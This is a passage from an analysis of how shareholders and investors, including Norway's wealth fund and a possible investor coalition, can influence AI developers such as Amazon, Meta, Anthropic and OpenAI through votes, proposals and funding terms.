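With the founders' votes excluded, support for the climate proposal was about the same at Alphabet and Meta as at Amazon. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) separately estimates that support for one vote per share was about 96% when all shares with ten votes each are excluded.

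Other investors clearly want more power at these companies, but most would not have used it for the AI proposals. Even the most popular AI proposal would have lost by about three to one. The proposals in the table were also only for reports or changes in oversight, so they are a poor guide to how investors would vote on a costly delay. Founder control protects a company from investors who want it to move faster as well as from those who want more caution, and the cautious group looks smaller.

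Getting a shareholder proposal onto the ballot has also become harder. Staff at the US securities regulator used to advise on whether a company could leave a proposal out, but largely stopped for the 2026 season. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals, and four still went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that proposals across the market fell from 951 to about 789, and that about 7% of those voted on won a majority.

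### What large investors ask for, and how they vote

Norway's fund has asked for more than most of these proposals did. *Responsible artificial intelligence*, by Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, sets out the fund's position that boards are accountable for AI, severe risks need extra controls, and independent experts should verify and regularly audit AI systems. The fund also supports comprehensive regulation, which would deal with free riding, since a law binds companies whose shareholders do nothing. The British investors L&G and Railpen have also published expectations, and public pension funds in San Francisco and Vermont have added AI oversight to their voting rules.

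The fund has been more cautious in its votes than in its statements. In 2025 it voted with the board on 94% of resolutions. It opposed a proposal for a report on AI training data because, according to Norges Bank Investment Management, the company did not appear to have significant gaps in managing the risk. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK reviewed nearly 29,000 proposals at 850 technology companies since 2013 and concluded that the fund had repeatedly voted against proposals that seemed to match its own expectations, according to Digi.no's *Å ikke velge er også et valg*.

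The fund says a minority shareholder should not manage companies in detail and can achieve more in private meetings. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it for AI. In the fund's list of topics from its 2025 meetings, climate change has a count of 422 and data privacy has 16, but AI has no separate entry.

Norway's wealth fund does sometimes oppose a powerful board. In November 2025 it announced that it would vote against reappointing Satya Nadella as Microsoft's chair and for a report on the risks of operating in countries with human rights concerns (Adomaitis, *Norway wealth fund to vote for human rights report at Microsoft AGM*). At the same meeting it sided with Microsoft against a proposal about how the company checks whether customers misuse its products. In October 2026 an expert committee recommended that the fund's managers take more responsibility for following up on companies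 (NHH, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026), which could lead to firmer voting.

No documented change in a frontier developer's safety conduct has followed from these expectations or votes. Meta's record on child safety suggests that a determined founder can hold out against shareholders. The company resisted shareholders who raised the issue for years, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

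### Which developers a coalition could add

Microsoft and Amazon are the best candidates for a coalition because each share has one vote. If 18.4% of the other votes at Amazon supported a public owner, the same level of support the climate report received, the owner would need about 39% of the shares for a majority instead of just over half. With 7.6% support, the average for AI proposals, it would need 46%. A coalition would make control cheaper, but the owner would still have to buy a very large stake. A smaller owner could use the same allies to embarrass a board or win an advisory vote.

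The 2026 listings let investors buy shares in AI developers but gave them limited influence over the companies. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Elon Musk dominates SpaceX, and at Anthropic the founders and the trust choose the directors. Anthropic could soon qualify for the Nasdaq-100 index, and funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares regardless of its safety record or voting rules.

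A coalition could try to persuade Anthropic's founders, who have more power than the trust's board seats suggest. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Even if enough founders left to end their special voting rights, those rights would end only after a 450-day transition. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that chief executive Dario Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" on safety. If he means it, investors will find him equally hard to move whether they want more speed or less.

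An investor coalition cannot outvote the people who control Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX. It has no votes at a laboratory that has never sold shares to its members, and it can do no more than a public owner about Chinese laboratories or open-weight models that have already been released.

OpenAI differs because it is unlisted and still raises money privately. Its foundation appoints the directors, so ordinary shares would not give investors control of the board. But an investor in a new funding round can ask for outside audits or access to test results before it pays. Sovereign funds with stakes in several laboratories are well placed to do this because they can invest large sums and gain little when one of their laboratories overtakes another. Some of these funds also want AI data centres and early access to models for their own countries, and may prefer to bargain for those instead.
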